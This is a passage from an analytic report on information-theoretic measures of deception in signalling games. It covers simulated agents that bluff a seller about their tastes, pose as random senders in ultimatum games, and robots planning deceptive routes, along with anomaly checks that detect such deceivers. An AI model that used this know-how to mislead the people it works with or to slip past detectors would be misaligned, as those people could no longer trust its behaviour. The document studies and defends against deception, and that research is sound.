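The receiver's own choices can also hide the evidence. Liang describes a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, a concept from Esponda and Pouzo, in which each player acts optimally on the closest available model, and those actions determine what evidence the player sees. In one example, a researcher sees an early reaction to a project and then decides how hard to work on it. Hard work leads to publication two thirds of the time after a positive reaction and one third of the time after a negative one, but the researcher thinks the figures are three quarters and one half. A researcher who works hard only after positive reactions never discovers the larger error, which is about negative ones. Similarly, a buyer who scraps failed machines without opening them never learns how many were sound.

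### Planning to be misread

Engineers have used the gap as a design target. Chen, Savas and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation*, consider a team of robots that has to spread itself over several locations while an adversary watches and tries to guess the final allocation. They assume that the adversary expects the team to take roughly the shortest routes, with some randomness. This gives an expected distribution of paths, Γᵢ, for each allocation i that the adversary considers possible. Let Γ be the distribution of paths the team actually takes, and let allocation 1 be the true one. Chen and colleagues define two kinds of deceptiveness:

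exaggeration = maxᵢ [D(Γ‖Γ₁) − D(Γ‖Γᵢ)],

ambiguity = −maxᵢ D(Γ‖Γᵢ).

The term D(Γ‖Γ₁) is the misinterpretation gap in the true state. Exaggeration subtracts from this term the divergence between the team's behaviour and what the adversary would expect of a decoy, so the team scores well only if its behaviour looks more like the decoy than like the truth. The difference equals the average evidence for the decoy, as an adversary would calculate it. Ambiguity instead rewards the team for staying close to all the expected distributions at once.

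The subtraction shows whether the reports point towards or away from the truth, which the divergence alone does not. When the lenient inspector examines a faulty machine, the reports diverge by 1.49 bits from what the buyer expects for a faulty machine, but by only 0.22 bits from what the buyer expects for a sound one. Each report therefore gives the buyer an average of 1.27 bits of apparent evidence that the machine is sound. An inspector who fails every faulty machine also departs from the careful policy, by 0.15 bits, but the difference is −3.17 bits because the reports are evidence that the machine is faulty.

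Infinite divergences are a practical problem because a path towards one allocation may be impossible under another. Chen and colleagues add a small constant to the probabilities and have the team deceive only for a fixed number of steps before heading for its real goals. They then find the best plan for exaggeration by solving one linear program for each candidate allocation, and the best plan for ambiguity by solving a single convex program. On a ten-by-ten grid with five deceptive steps, the exaggerating team first heads for the decoy, while the ambiguous team takes a route plausible for both allocations.

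They tested these plans on 320 people, who watched sample paths unfold and guessed the goals. The score combined correctness with confidence, so a confident wrong answer scored lowest. People scored lower against both deceptive plans than against a team behaving as the model expects, mostly before step 16 of 20. By the end nearly everyone could tell where the robots were going. Exaggeration fooled people more than ambiguity did, and warning them about the deception had no consistent effect.

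The study also exposed a weakness in the assumed policy. Participants did better when the true goals were near the starting point, even after the researchers mirrored the map, which suggests that they expected nearby goals to begin with. The divergences measure distance from the modeled adversary, which differed somewhat from the real observers.

### Signals that the receiver has to learn

A sender can also suffer from being misread. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a sender commits in advance to a policy to influence a receiver's decisions, and the usual theory assumes the receiver knows this policy. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) drops that assumption. Its receiver counts how often each state has accompanied each message and treats these frequencies as the true probabilities, so the assumed policy is an estimate that improves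 with experience.

They prove an upper limit on what the sender loses by this after k rounds, if the sender's payoffs lie between 0 and 1:

loss ≤ Σ √(P(m)/k) × ν(m)/d(m).

The sum is over the messages m. P(m) is how often the sender sends m, ν(m) measures how uncertain the state remains after m, and d(m) is the distance from the correct posterior to the nearest belief at which the receiver would switch to another act. The loss is small if each message leaves little uncertainty about the state and makes one act clearly the best.

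The lenient inspector's "pass" does badly on both counts. A buyer who sees it should give "sound" a probability of 0.5625, and one who buys whenever "sound" is more likely than not would switch at 0.5. The upper limit on the loss is about 7.9/√k, nine tenths of it due to the "pass", so guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 takes about 6,200 rounds. The actual loss may well be much smaller.

Probine and colleagues also prove that, in a family of games with n equally likely states, the number of rounds has to grow at least as fast as n⁴ for the sender to come within 1/n of the best possible payoff. In a comparable game where the leader commits to a mixture of actions but has no private information, growth of n³ log n is enough. The sender needs more rounds because the receiver has to learn what each message means separately, and in these games no single message arrives often.

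A sender who wants people to learn the policy should therefore use few messages and make each one point clearly to an act. Probine and colleagues simulated a city in which a planner sends alerts about 20 possible incidents to visitors who want to stay near the centre. When they optimised the alerts for visitors with 100 rounds of experience, nearly all of the planner's benefit came from two signals, compared with four under the policy that would be best if every visitor already knew it. In these cases a gap reflects the visitors' inexperience, and the sender would benefit from closing it.

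### When the gap is unknown or irrelevant

Calculating the gap requires both policies. Alon and colleagues had both because they built both agents. With people, an investigator can estimate the actual policy by checking enough machines, but the assumed policy is in the buyer's head, and the buyer's reaction to a report does not fully reveal it. For example, one buyer might assume pass rates of 90% for sound machines and 10% for faulty ones, while another, who thinks the inspector is very strict, assumes 9% and 1%. After a "pass", both are 90% sure that the machine is sound, because only the ratio of the pass rates matters, but their gaps from the lenient inspector's actual policy are 0.745 and 3.22 bits.

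A gap can also be large because of behaviour unrelated to the state. Suppose the buyer thinks the inspector signs 99% of reports in blue ink, whatever the machine's condition, but the inspector always uses black. The ink colour alone produces a gap of 6.64 bits on every report, more than twice the gap for the reversed inspector. But the buyer expects black ink equally rarely for sound and faulty machines, so seeing it doesn't change the buyer's beliefs about the machine.

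A small gap can also accompany a serious misjudgment. The buyer who thought one faulty machine in a million would pass, when the real figure was one in a thousand, had a gap of less than a hundredth of a bit. If the machine is a parachute release, that buyer has underestimated the danger by a factor of a thousand.

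## How the measures fit together

For the lenient inspector and the trusting buyer, mutual information is 0.047 bits, belief movement is 0.531, the misinterpretation gap is 0.745 and the average belief error is 0.467. Three equations connect these quantities. They hold for any number of states and messages, as long as the receiver updates by Bayes' rule and has the right prior. The first equation also requires the receiver to know the sender's actual policy. The derivations and the inspectors' figures are original to this report, but every step is a textbook identity from the study of communication channels. The identities apply here because, as Martínez points out, a signalling game has the same structure as a channel with an encoder and a decoder.

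The inspector actually sends message m with frequency σ(m) across all machines, and the buyer expects it with frequency τ(m). The posterior p(s|m) follows from the inspector's actual policy, and q(s|m) is the posterior the buyer holds.

### Movement under the right policy

A buyer who knows the actual policy holds the warranted posterior, so the average belief movement is

Σ σ(m) Σ p(s|m) log₂ (p(s|m)/P(s)).

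The product σ(m) p(s|m) is the probability that state s and message m occur together. The formula therefore averages the logarithm over states and messages as they really occur. The logarithm is the difference between log₂(1/P(s)), which averages to the entropy before the message, and log₂(1/p(s|m)), which averages to the entropy that remains after it. Hence

average belief movement = H(S) − H(S|M) = I(S;M).

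A "pass" from the lenient inspector moves a well-informed buyer's beliefs by 0.011 bits, and a "fail" moves them by 0.189 bits. Since 80% of reports are passes, the average is 0.8 × 0.011 + 0.2 × 0.189 = 0.047 bits, which is the mutual information.

The equation holds only on average. *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth*, a 2025 paper on statistical learning, describes mutual information as a property of the whole experiment, not of any one posterior. Suppose 90% of machines are sound and a careful inspector fails one. The buyer's belief that the machine is sound falls from 90% to 50%, a movement of 0.737 bits, but the buyer is now less certain than before, and the entropy has risen by 0.531 bits. A "pass" moves the buyer by only 0.096 bits and lowers the entropy by 0.374. Weighted by how often each report occurs, the movement and the fall in entropy both average 0.211 bits.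 *Elements of Information Theory*, a standard textbook, gives the example of a court case, where a particular piece of evidence may increase uncertainty although evidence reduces it on average. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (2011) adds that the divergence shows that a belief has changed, but not which of the two beliefs is more informative.

If the buyer assumes the wrong policy, the beliefs inside the logarithm no longer match the frequencies outside it, and the equation fails. The movement the buyer *expects* equals the mutual information under the assumed policy. The trusting buyer expects an average movement of 0.531 bits and gets exactly that from the lenient inspector, so the buyer can't tell from the size of the movement that anything is wrong.

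### Splitting the gap

The next equation uses the chain rule for divergence. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) show in *Information Theory* that the divergence between two joint distributions of a pair of variables equals the divergence for one variable plus the average divergence for the other once the first is known. Either variable can come first.

Apply this to pairs of a machine's condition and its report. The pair really occurs with probability P(s)σ(m|s), while the buyer expects it with probability P(s)τ(m|s). If the condition comes first, its own divergence is zero, because the buyer has the right prior, and what remains is the misinterpretation gap. If the report comes first, the total is the divergence between the real and expected frequencies of the reports, plus the average divergence from the warranted posterior to the held one. Both totals describe the same thing, so

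misinterpretation gap = D(real‖expected message frequencies) + average belief error.

The lenient inspector passes 80% of machines and the buyer expects 50%. The divergence between these frequencies is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.278 bits.

The belief error is 0.550 bits after a "pass" and 0.133 bits after a "fail", which averages to 0.467 bits. The sum is 0.278 + 0.467 = 0.745 bits, as it should be.

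Neither term can be negative, so the average belief error never exceeds the gap, but it can be much smaller. When the inspector used black ink and the buyer expected blue, the whole gap of 6.64 bits came from the buyer's wrong expectation about how often each ink colour is used, and the error in the buyer's beliefs about machines was zero.

The split also explains why the two buyers who were both 90% sure after a "pass" had such different gaps, 0.745 and 3.22 bits. Their average belief errors are almost the same, 0.467 and 0.472 bits. Nearly all the difference between the gaps comes from the pass rate, because the second buyer thought the inspector was very strict and expected only 5% of machines to pass.

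### When messages do more harm than good

On one machine, the buyer's gain in logarithmic score is log₂(q(s|m)/P(s)). Bringing in the warranted posterior splits this into two parts:

log₂ (q(s|m)/P(s)) = log₂ (p(s|m)/P(s)) − log₂ (p(s|m)/q(s|m)).

Averaged over the machines and reports that really occur, the first part is the mutual information and the second is the average belief error. Therefore

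average gain in score = mutual information − average belief error.

This is Braghieri's formula for a biased decoder with the right prior. It gave −0.420 bits for the lenient inspector. On average, messages make the receiver less accurate exactly when the belief error exceeds the mutual information.

The same subtraction works for each message separately, with the divergence of the warranted posterior from the prior replacing the mutual information. A "pass" from the lenient inspector gains the buyer 0.011 − 0.550 = −0.539 bits, and a "fail" gains 0.189 − 0.133 = 0.056 bits. Only the passes do harm, since a fail is slightly useful even to a buyer who misreads it. *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* (2024) uses an expression of this form to value a dataset by how much closer it brings a belief to the posterior that two datasets together support.

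After a "pass", a buyer who knows the inspector is lenient still has an average penalty of 0.989 bits. The trusting buyer's error adds 0.550 bits, for a total of 1.539. This is 0.539 bits more than the 1-bit penalty before the report, which confirms the loss from a "pass".

If an inspector passes 90% of sound machines, a trusting buyer would do better on average to ignore the reports once the inspector also passes more than about 43.5% of faulty ones. At that break-even point, the reports carry 0.189 bits of information, and the buyer loses the same amount by misreading them. An inspector who passes 30% of faulty machines, three times the share the buyer believes, still leaves the buyer better informed on average.

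The belief error cannot exceed the gap, so the receiver is guaranteed to gain when the gap is smaller than the mutual information. The rogue sender, who uses a signal more informatively than the rest of the population, meets this condition, with a gap of 0.333 bits and signals that carry 0.918 bits. The receiver has the wrong model of the rogue but still gains 0.704 bits from it on average, compared with 0.317 from a typical sender.

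A message can improve accuracy even when the gap is large. The buyer who takes a careful inspector for a lenient one has a gap of 0.573 bits, slightly more than the 0.531 bits of information in the reports. But 0.322 bits of that gap come from the pass rate. The belief error is therefore only 0.251 bits, and the buyer gains 0.280 bits. Excessive trust and excessive doubt can produce gaps of similar size but have opposite effects on accuracy.

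A second report can leave the buyer worse off. Suppose two lenient inspectors independently examine each machine, and the buyer believes both are careful. Two passes make the buyer almost 99% sure that the machine is sound, when the right figure is 62%. Together the reports carry 0.091 bits, nearly twice as much as one report, but the average belief error rises to 0.988 bits. The buyer's loss grows from 0.420 to 0.897 bits per machine.

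### Four inspectors and one trusting buyer

The table applies the equations to four inspectors. The buyer assumes each one is careful. All figures are averages in bits per report, and the last column is the gain in logarithmic score.

| Inspector | Mutual information | Belief movement | Misinterpretation gap | Belief error | Net accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | +0.531 |
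| Lenient | 0.047 | 0.531 | 0.745 | 0.467 | −0.420 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 0.531 | 1.737 | 0.737 | −0.737 |
| Reversed | 0.531 | 0.531 | 2.536 | 2.536 | −2.005 |

We can interpret the last column in terms of betting. Suppose the buyer bets all their money on each machine's condition before opening it, splitting the money between the possible conditions in proportion to their beliefs, and the money on the correct condition is doubled. With the careful inspector, the buyer's money typically grows by about 45% per machine. With the lenient inspector it shrinks by about a quarter, and with the reversed inspector by about three quarters.

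As before, mutual information does not separate the careful inspector from the reversed one, and belief movement does not separate any of the four.

The gap ranks these inspectors in the same order as the belief error, but it also counts surprises that don't make the buyer's beliefs less accurate. Suppose a fifth inspector tosses a coin for each machine. The coin-tosser's reports carry no information, like those of the inspector who passes everything, and the belief error is 0.737 bits for both. But the gap is 0.737 bits for the coin-tosser and 1.737 bits for the inspector who passes everything. The extra bit comes entirely from that inspector's pass rate, which is 100%, while the coin-tosser's is the expected 50%.

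Belief error leaves out the true information that messages carry. The sceptical buyer still gained from the careful inspector's reports despite an error of 0.251 bits, because the reports carried 0.531 bits. With an uninformative sender, the same error would have made the buyer's beliefs less accurate overall. Net accuracy subtracts the error from the information, so the same value can result from different amounts of each. It is zero for a buyer who correctly ignores a coin-tosser and makes no error, and also for a trusting buyer whose inspector passes 43.5% of faulty machines, because that buyer's error cancels out the information in the reports.

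Once the buyer learns the actual policy, the gap and the belief error fall to zero, and belief movement and net accuracy both equal the mutual information. These last three measures are then 0.531 bits for both the careful and the reversed inspector, 0.047 bits for the lenient one and zero for the one who passes everything. The reversed inspector therefore no longer scores as more deceptive than the careful one on any of the five measures.

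### The gap as evidence

A buyer who opens every machine gathers evidence against the assumed policy at a rate equal to the gap. For a buyer who sees only the reports, the rate is only the part of the gap that comes from differences in message frequencies. The rest of the gap is the average error in the buyer's beliefs, which counting reports cannot reveal.

Suppose the buyer starts with even odds between the assumed policy and the inspector's actual one, and wants odds of 20 to 1 against the assumed policy. This takes log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits of evidence. With the lenient inspector, the average evidence reaches that level after about 6 reports (4.32/0.745) if the buyer opens the machines, and after about 16 (4.32/0.278) if the buyer only counts passes.

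| Inspector | Reports needed, opening machines | Reports needed, counting passes |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 6 | 16 |
| Passes everything | 3 | 5 |
| Reversed | 2 | Never enough |

At these points the average evidence is sufficient, but some buyers get there sooner than others by chance. A buyer who continues until the odds reach 20 to 1 needs slightly more reports on average, because the last report usually carries the evidence past the target. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that the average evidence at the stopping point equals the average number of observations multiplied by the divergence. For the lenient inspector, this gives averages of about 8 reports with opening and 17 without.

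The buyer also has to suspect the right kind of inspector. If the buyer's only alternative is an inspector who passes 99% of all machines, evidence builds up at 0.08 bits per opened machine instead of 0.745, and reaching 20 to 1 takes about 54 machines.

A buyer who only counts how many machines pass cannot detect the reversed inspector or the coin-tosser, because both pass half of all machines, just as a careful inspector would. A dishonest inspector who knows that buyers check the pass rate can therefore avoid detection by failing one sound machine for every extra faulty one that passes.

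*Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies senders in this position. In its example, 30% of a dealer's cars are good. The dealer promises a test that passes all of these and three sevenths of the rest, so 60% of cars pass and half of those are good. The dealer can instead fail every good car and pass an equal number of additional bad ones. The pass rate is still 60%, but every car that passes is bad. If buyers keep buying the cars that pass, the dealer sells as many as before and keeps the good ones, which are worth more to the dealer unsold than bad ones are.

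The frequency divergence here is zero, but the gap is infinite because the promised test never fails a good car. A buyer who inspected a failed car and found it good would know that the dealer had broken the promise.

Lin and Liu call a policy credible if the sender cannot profit from a change that keeps the message frequencies the same. The dealer's promise is not credible. But a school that grades its students in the same proportions can make a credible promise if it gains more from placing a strong student in a job than from placing a weak one, because swapping their grades would then hurt the school. Published pass rates or grade distributions can therefore be enough to keep some senders honest, depending on the senders' interests, which the quantities in the equations don't include.

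### When the prior is wrong too

A receiver may also be wrong about how common the states are. Taking the condition first in the chain rule then leaves an extra term, the divergence of the receiver's prior from the true one:

D(true‖assumed prior) + gap = D(real‖expected message frequencies) + average belief error.

The gain in score changes as well, because the receiver starts from a worse position and has more to gain:

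average gain in score = mutual information + D(true‖assumed prior) − average belief error.

Substituting the first of these into the second removes the prior's error:

average gain in score = mutual information + D(real‖expected message frequencies) − gap.

This last form holds whether the prior is right or wrong, although a wrong prior changes the message frequencies that the receiver expects.

Suppose a buyer thinks that 90% of machines are sound, when only half are, and correctly believes that the inspector is careful. The prior's error is 0.737 bits. The gap is zero, so the equation divides this error between the message frequencies (0.380 bits) and the average belief error (0.357 bits), which means the reports remove about half of the buyer's error. The gain is 0.531 + 0.380 = 0.911 bits, more than a buyer with the right prior would get from the same reports. In general, a receiver who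 knows the policy but has the wrong prior is, on average, no further from the warranted belief after a message than the prior was from the truth. However, belief movement averages 0.416 bits, so it no longer matches the mutual information of 0.531 bits.

Two mistakes can conceal each other. If the same buyer takes the lenient inspector to be careful, the buyer expects 82% of machines to pass, because the buyer believes most are sound. In reality 80% pass, because the inspector is lenient with the many faulty ones. The pass rate is close to what the buyer expects, but the average belief error is 1.480 bits, three times that of the trusting buyer with the right prior, and the reports reduce the buyer's score by 0.696 bits on average. From the pass rate alone, the buyer would need more than 2,000 reports to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the truth. If the buyer also opened the machines,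 about three reports would be enough.

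## The three measures applied to one game between a buyer and a seller

Alon and colleagues calculated all three measures for a simulated shopping trip, in which a buyer's behaviour reveals the buyer's tastes and a seller uses that information to set prices. They wanted to see whether deception and scepticism would appear in agents that pursue only their own reward.

The players meet only once, in three stages:

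1. The buyer enters a T-shaped maze with an apple at the end of one arm and an orange at the end of the other, walks to one of them and eats it.
2. The seller, who has watched and knows the distances but not the buyer's tastes, sets a price for each fruit.
3. The buyer has to buy one of the two fruits at the seller's price.

Write r(i) for the value of fruit i to the buyer, d(i) for the distance to it and m(i) for its price. If the buyer first walks to fruit i and later buys fruit j, then

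buyer's utility = [r(i) − d(i)] + [r(j) − m(j)],

seller's utility = m(j).

The two values always sum to 10, and so do the two distances and the two prices. A buyer who values the apple at 7 therefore values the orange at 3, and charging more for one fruit means charging less for the other. The seller starts with a uniform prior over the apple's value, from 0 to 10. Here, the apple's value is the state and the buyer's first choice is the message.

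The buyer usually takes the better option but sometimes errs, following a *softmax* rule. If the apple is better than the orange by Δ, the buyer takes it with probability

P(apple) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)),

where the "temperature" T sets how noisy the choices are. A buyer who thinks only about the first stage has Δ = 2[r(apple) − d(apple)], because of the constraints on the sums. Alon and colleagues use the figure 0.5, which they call an inverse temperature in one place and a temperature in another. Only the second fits their remark that such a buyer is almost certain to take an apple worth 6 at a distance of 5. With T = 0.5 the probability is 98%, whereas with an inverse temperature of 0.5 it would be 73%.

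### Five levels of reasoning

In psychology, *theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe and want. Alon and colleagues give their agents different levels of this ability. Each agent above the lowest level assumes that the other player is exactly one level below it.

| Level | Agent | How it reasons |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Naive buyer | Takes the best fruit at each stage and ignores the seller |
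| 0 | Trusting seller | Assumes a naive buyer and infers tastes from the first choice |
| 1 | Strategic buyer | Works out how a trusting seller will set prices, and plans the first choice accordingly |
| 2 | Sceptical seller | Assumes a strategic buyer and reinterprets the first choice |
| 3 | Level-3 buyer | Plans around a sceptical seller |

All the buyers have the same utility function, and so do the sellers. They differ only in their model of the other player.

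The trusting seller applies Bayes' rule as if the buyer were following the naive buyer's policy. If the buyer walks eight steps for an apple, the seller concludes that the apple is worth at least about 8 and charges slightly less than that.

The strategic buyer exploits this. Suppose the apple is one step away and the orange nine, and the buyer values them at 0.5 and 9.5. If we ignore the noise in the choices, walking to the orange gains the buyer 0.5. But the seller then learns that the orange is worth at least 9 and charges 9 for it, so the buyer gains only another 0.5 from the purchase. If the buyer eats the unwanted apple instead, at a loss of 0.5, the seller learns only that the apple is worth at least 1. The seller then maximises average revenue by pricing the apple at 5.25, which leaves the orange at 4.75. The buyer gains 4.75 from buying the orange, for a total of 4.25 instead of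 1.

Alon and colleagues found this bluff wherever the apple was up to about two steps away, where the strategic buyer took it whatever its value. They also describe two subtler distortions. At a distance of 7, the trusting seller expects the buyer to become more likely than not to take the apple once it is worth 7, but the strategic buyer does so only once it is worth about 7.5. The seller therefore underestimates how much the buyer likes apples, and the buyer gets a discount. In the middle of the maze, a buyer who values the apple at 6 takes it only about half the time, because the seller then charges about 6.25 for whichever fruit the buyer took and 3.75 for the other. Taking the apple gains 1 now and 0.25 later, while taking the orange loses 1 now and gains 2.25 later, so either choice gains 1.25 in total.

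### What the measures show in different parts of the maze

Alon and colleagues plot each measure against the distance to the apple but print no values. They report that the naive buyer's choice is most informative when the two fruits are about equally far away. Calculated from the choice rule, the mutual information between tastes and first choice is 0.88 bits in the middle of the maze. It falls to 0.36 bits when the apple is one step away, because nearly everyone takes a fruit that close.

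The mutual information falls for the strategic buyer, especially when one of the fruits is near. It is practically zero when the apple is one step away. Unlike the agents that Strouse and colleagues trained, the buyer hides its tastes only because doing so lowers the price.

When the apple is very close and the buyer takes it, the sceptical seller's beliefs do not move, and the seller prices the two fruits equally. As the apple gets further away and the buyer loses more by bluffing, the seller raises the apple's price after an apple choice, but by less than the extra distance. In a note on the 2022 workshop version of the study, Alon and colleagues say that such sellers dismiss the buyer's actions as "cheap-talk", which in game theory means messages that can be sent without loss to the sender. The description fits the nearby apple, which the buyer can take with almost no loss.

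The sceptical seller doubts one message, not the buyer in general. In the other half of the maze, where the apple is further away than the orange, a bluffing buyer would take the orange, so the seller treats choosing the apple there as very strong evidence that the buyer likes apples. The plots of belief movement don't show this because they cover only the more likely choice at each distance, which is the nearer fruit.

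Belief movement depends on the position as well as the seller. When the apple is one step away, an apple choice moves even the trusting seller's beliefs by only 0.09 bits, compared with 0.88 bits in the middle of the maze. An orange choice would move the same seller's beliefs by 2.73 bits. Low movement shows scepticism only when we compare two sellers who have seen the same choice at the same distance.

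Alon and colleagues report a large gap between the trusting seller's assumed policy and the strategic buyer's actual one. The gap is much smaller for the sceptical seller facing the level-3 buyer, who has little room left to deceive. This buyer mostly has to copy the strategic buyer, or the seller would put a very high price on the preferred fruit. In the lecture slides *Mind Games*, Dayan calls this buyer the "cornered hacker". Its mutual information is slightly below the strategic buyer's in some positions, and in the middle of the maze the two tend to move in opposite directions. Between distances of 4 and 5, for example, the strategic buyer's falls while the level-3 buyer's rises. Alon and colleagues infer from this that the level-3 buyer hides more wherever the strategic buyer would have leaked more. That may be right, but the evidence is the shape of two curves over a short stretch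 of the maze.

The following values, in bits, are for an apple one step away. They come from the choice rule and from the prices that maximise the seller's average revenue, so the gaps in particular are approximate.

| Pairing | Mutual information | Seller's belief movement after an apple choice | Misinterpretation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive buyer, trusting seller | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Strategic buyer, trusting seller | Below 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
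| Strategic buyer, sceptical seller | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 | 0 |
| Naive buyer, sceptical seller | 0.36 | Below 0.01 | 0.70 |

### Whether the gap measures how well a deception works

Alon and colleagues interpret the gap as a measure of both the buyer's success and the seller's error. The formula for the gap includes neither beliefs nor payoffs, but in this game we can check whether the gap tracks either.

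The figure of 0.33 bits for the strategic buyer and the trusting seller overstates the error in the seller's beliefs. About 0.14 bits come from the seller's wrong expectation of how often buyers take the apple, and only 0.19 are belief error. The trusting seller thinks that an apple choice rules out a value below about 1, when it rules out nothing.

The gap is a worse guide to the payoffs. Ignoring noise again, when the apple is one step away, a trusting seller earns an average of 5.41 from naive buyers but 4.99 from strategic ones. A sceptical seller, who knows exactly what the strategic buyers are doing, earns 5.00 from them. Only about 0.01 of the trusting seller's loss of about 0.42 is therefore due to misreading the buyers. The rest is due to the fall in mutual information, because a seller who can't tell orange lovers from apple lovers can't charge one group more than the other, however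 well the seller understands the bluff. The gap is 0.33 bits for the trusting seller and zero for the sceptical one, yet they earn nearly the same.

This is one position in the maze, chosen because the calculation is simple there. The seller probably loses more from misreading the buyer further into the maze, where the strategic buyer's choices still carry information and the trusting seller draws the wrong conclusion from them. But this one position is enough to show that the gap can't be a general measure of how much a deception gains.

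The last row of the table shows a more basic difficulty. When a sceptical seller meets a naive buyer, the gap is about 0.70 bits, twice as large as when a strategic buyer meets a trusting seller. The naive buyer has no model of the seller and is not trying to deceive anyone, so the whole gap comes from the seller's suspicion. The seller is mistaken without having been deceived, like the British driver who misread the German signs.

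### Limits of the simulation

These results all come from simulated agents playing a single game once. The work has not yet shown that people behave the same way in the maze. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason about others to an average depth of 1.6 levels, which would make the level-3 buyer unusual. Deep reasoning also takes a lot of computation, because the number of planning problems an agent has to solve grows exponentially with its level.

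Several features of the game make these results more likely. The seller sees the buyer's choice perfectly, and the buyer can't refuse to shop. Because the values must sum to 10, liking one fruit means disliking the other, so one choice reveals something about both. The extreme positions encourage bluffing, and a seller who could design the shop might avoid them. Alon and colleagues suggest that further levels of reasoning may bring diminishing benefits, since scepticism at level 2 leaves little room for deception at level 3. They limit this claim to settings like theirs, which seems right because it is based on three types of buyer.

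They also point out that reasoning about other minds does not by itself produce deception. It does in this game because the buyer wants low prices and the seller wants high ones.

### Suspicion of a harmless sender

A weakness of the strict ladder is that an agent at level 2 is certain that it faces one at level 1. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* examines what happens when the opponent is not at level 1. The game is now an *ultimatum game* repeated for 12 rounds. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed. Otherwise, both get nothing.

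There are two kinds of level −1 sender. One makes random offers. The other, a *threshold sender*, starts by offering nothing and raises its offer after each rejection, as long as it keeps a minimum share of 0.1 or 0.5. A level 0 receiver soon works out which kind it is facing. It keeps rejecting a threshold sender's offers until they improve, but accepts any offer from a random sender that is above the receiver's own minimum, since rejecting it achieves nothing.

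A level 1 sender exploits this by posing as a random sender. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which a threshold sender would rarely make, then offers the minimum for the rest of the game, and the receiver keeps accepting. A level 2 receiver detects the pretense and earns more against this sender than the level 0 receiver does.

The same sophistication hurts the receiver against simple senders. In simulations with 20 random seeds for each pairing, the level 2 receiver needed about five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for the level 0 receiver, because it had to consider that the randomness might be an act. It did worse against threshold senders. Their very low opening offers did not look like those of a level 1 sender posing as random, so the receiver concluded that the senders were random and accepted most of their offers. Threshold senders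 raise their offers only after a rejection, and the receiver never rejected enough offers to find this out.

The receiver loses money here because of a false belief that nobody tried to cause. *Between prudence and paranoia*, which Alon, Schulz and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2023, is an earlier version of this work. That pilot used a shorter game, noisier choices and no minimum for the receiver, and gave similar results.

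In a further simulation, the researchers raised the softmax temperature from 0.01 to 1, so that all the non-random senders behaved erratically. The level 2 receiver still mistook a random sender for a level 1 sender, but now attributed its behavior to noisy choices rather than pretense. The researchers conclude that randomness makes the receiver suspect a trick only if the receiver sees it as intended. They offer this as a possible explanation of paranoia, in which people see hostile intentions where there are none. So far, this is only a hypothesis about patients. To test it, they propose having people play against computer partners of different levels, and predict that more paranoid people will attribute too much sophistication to the simple ones.

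One remedy would be to let an agent consider several levels at once, each with some probability. The receiver could then learn that a sender is simple, but the calculation would be harder.

### Noticing behaviour that no model fits

A receiver at a low level has the opposite problem, because the sender that is deceiving it is not among the possibilities it considers. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, ask whether such a receiver can at least notice that something is wrong. (The aleph, ℵ, stands for opponents outside the receiver's model.)

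They no longer use the three measures. A policy counts as deceptive for them if it meets four conditions:

- It earns the deceiver at least as much as any other policy would.
- For some period, the victim considers a false type of opponent at least as likely as the true one.
- The victim acts on this belief and does worse than a player who could see through the deception.
- The victim does not detect it.

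The second condition concerns beliefs, and the first and third concern payoffs. The victim can't know what it would have earned without the deception, so its loss is estimated by comparing its actual reward with the reward it expected. Dayan lists the three information measures side by side for the shopping game but not for the ultimatum game.

The test case is again a level 1 sender posing as random in a 12-round ultimatum game. Without any defence, the receiver believed throughout that the sender was random, and the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's threshold.

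Bayes' rule does not protect the receiver against this, because it only compares the candidates with one another and does not test whether all of them are bad. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with probability 1/11, so it is exactly as likely to make twelve offers of 0.1 in a row as any other sequence of twelve. A threshold sender would hardly ever have made the high opening offer, so "random" remains the best explanation however repetitive the later offers become.

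Alon and colleagues add two checks to detect a sender who fits none of the types the receiver knows. The first tests whether the offers are typical of each known type. The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from each type, compresses them with the file-compression program gzip, and does the same with the real offers. Repetitive sequences compress much better than random ones, so a "random" sender who keeps offering 0.1 stands out. The second check compares the receiver's total reward with the totals in simulated games. A random sender would offer 0.5 on average, so a long run of low offers fails this check too. If every known type fails, the receiver concludes that it is facing an opponent it can't model and rejects all further offers.

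In the first check, a receiver who does not know the actual policy is in effect testing for a misinterpretation gap. The second check adds whether the receiver is losing out, which the gap does not measure.

Rejecting everything also costs the receiver money, but it works as a threat because the simulated sender knows how the checks operate and can predict when it will fail them. The sender still posed as random, but to avoid setting off the checks it had to vary its offers and make enough generous ones. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of this study, reports that the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40% with one choice of settings. It also reports a similar benefit in a zero-sum game, where the defence is to play as if the opponent will do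 the worst it can.

A fairer ratio does not guarantee that the receiver earns more, since both players get nothing once the receiver stops accepting. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings for the two checks, with 50 simulations of each. Under strict settings, the receiver often mistook a truly random sender for an impostor and turned down good offers. Against the sender with the low threshold, some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with having no checks. The sender with the high threshold would engage only when the checks were lax. No combination was best against all three senders.

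The checks are difficult to tune because the receiver has no model of the deceiver and so can't estimate how often it will miss one. It can estimate how often it will raise a false alarm by simulating the senders it knows. An alarm also doesn't reveal its cause, which the preprint acknowledges could be an innocent mistake or a wrong prior. The preprint also acknowledges that an oversensitive receiver would look paranoid even if it did no deep reasoning about the sender's mind.

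## Whether a receiver who knows the sender's policy can be deceived

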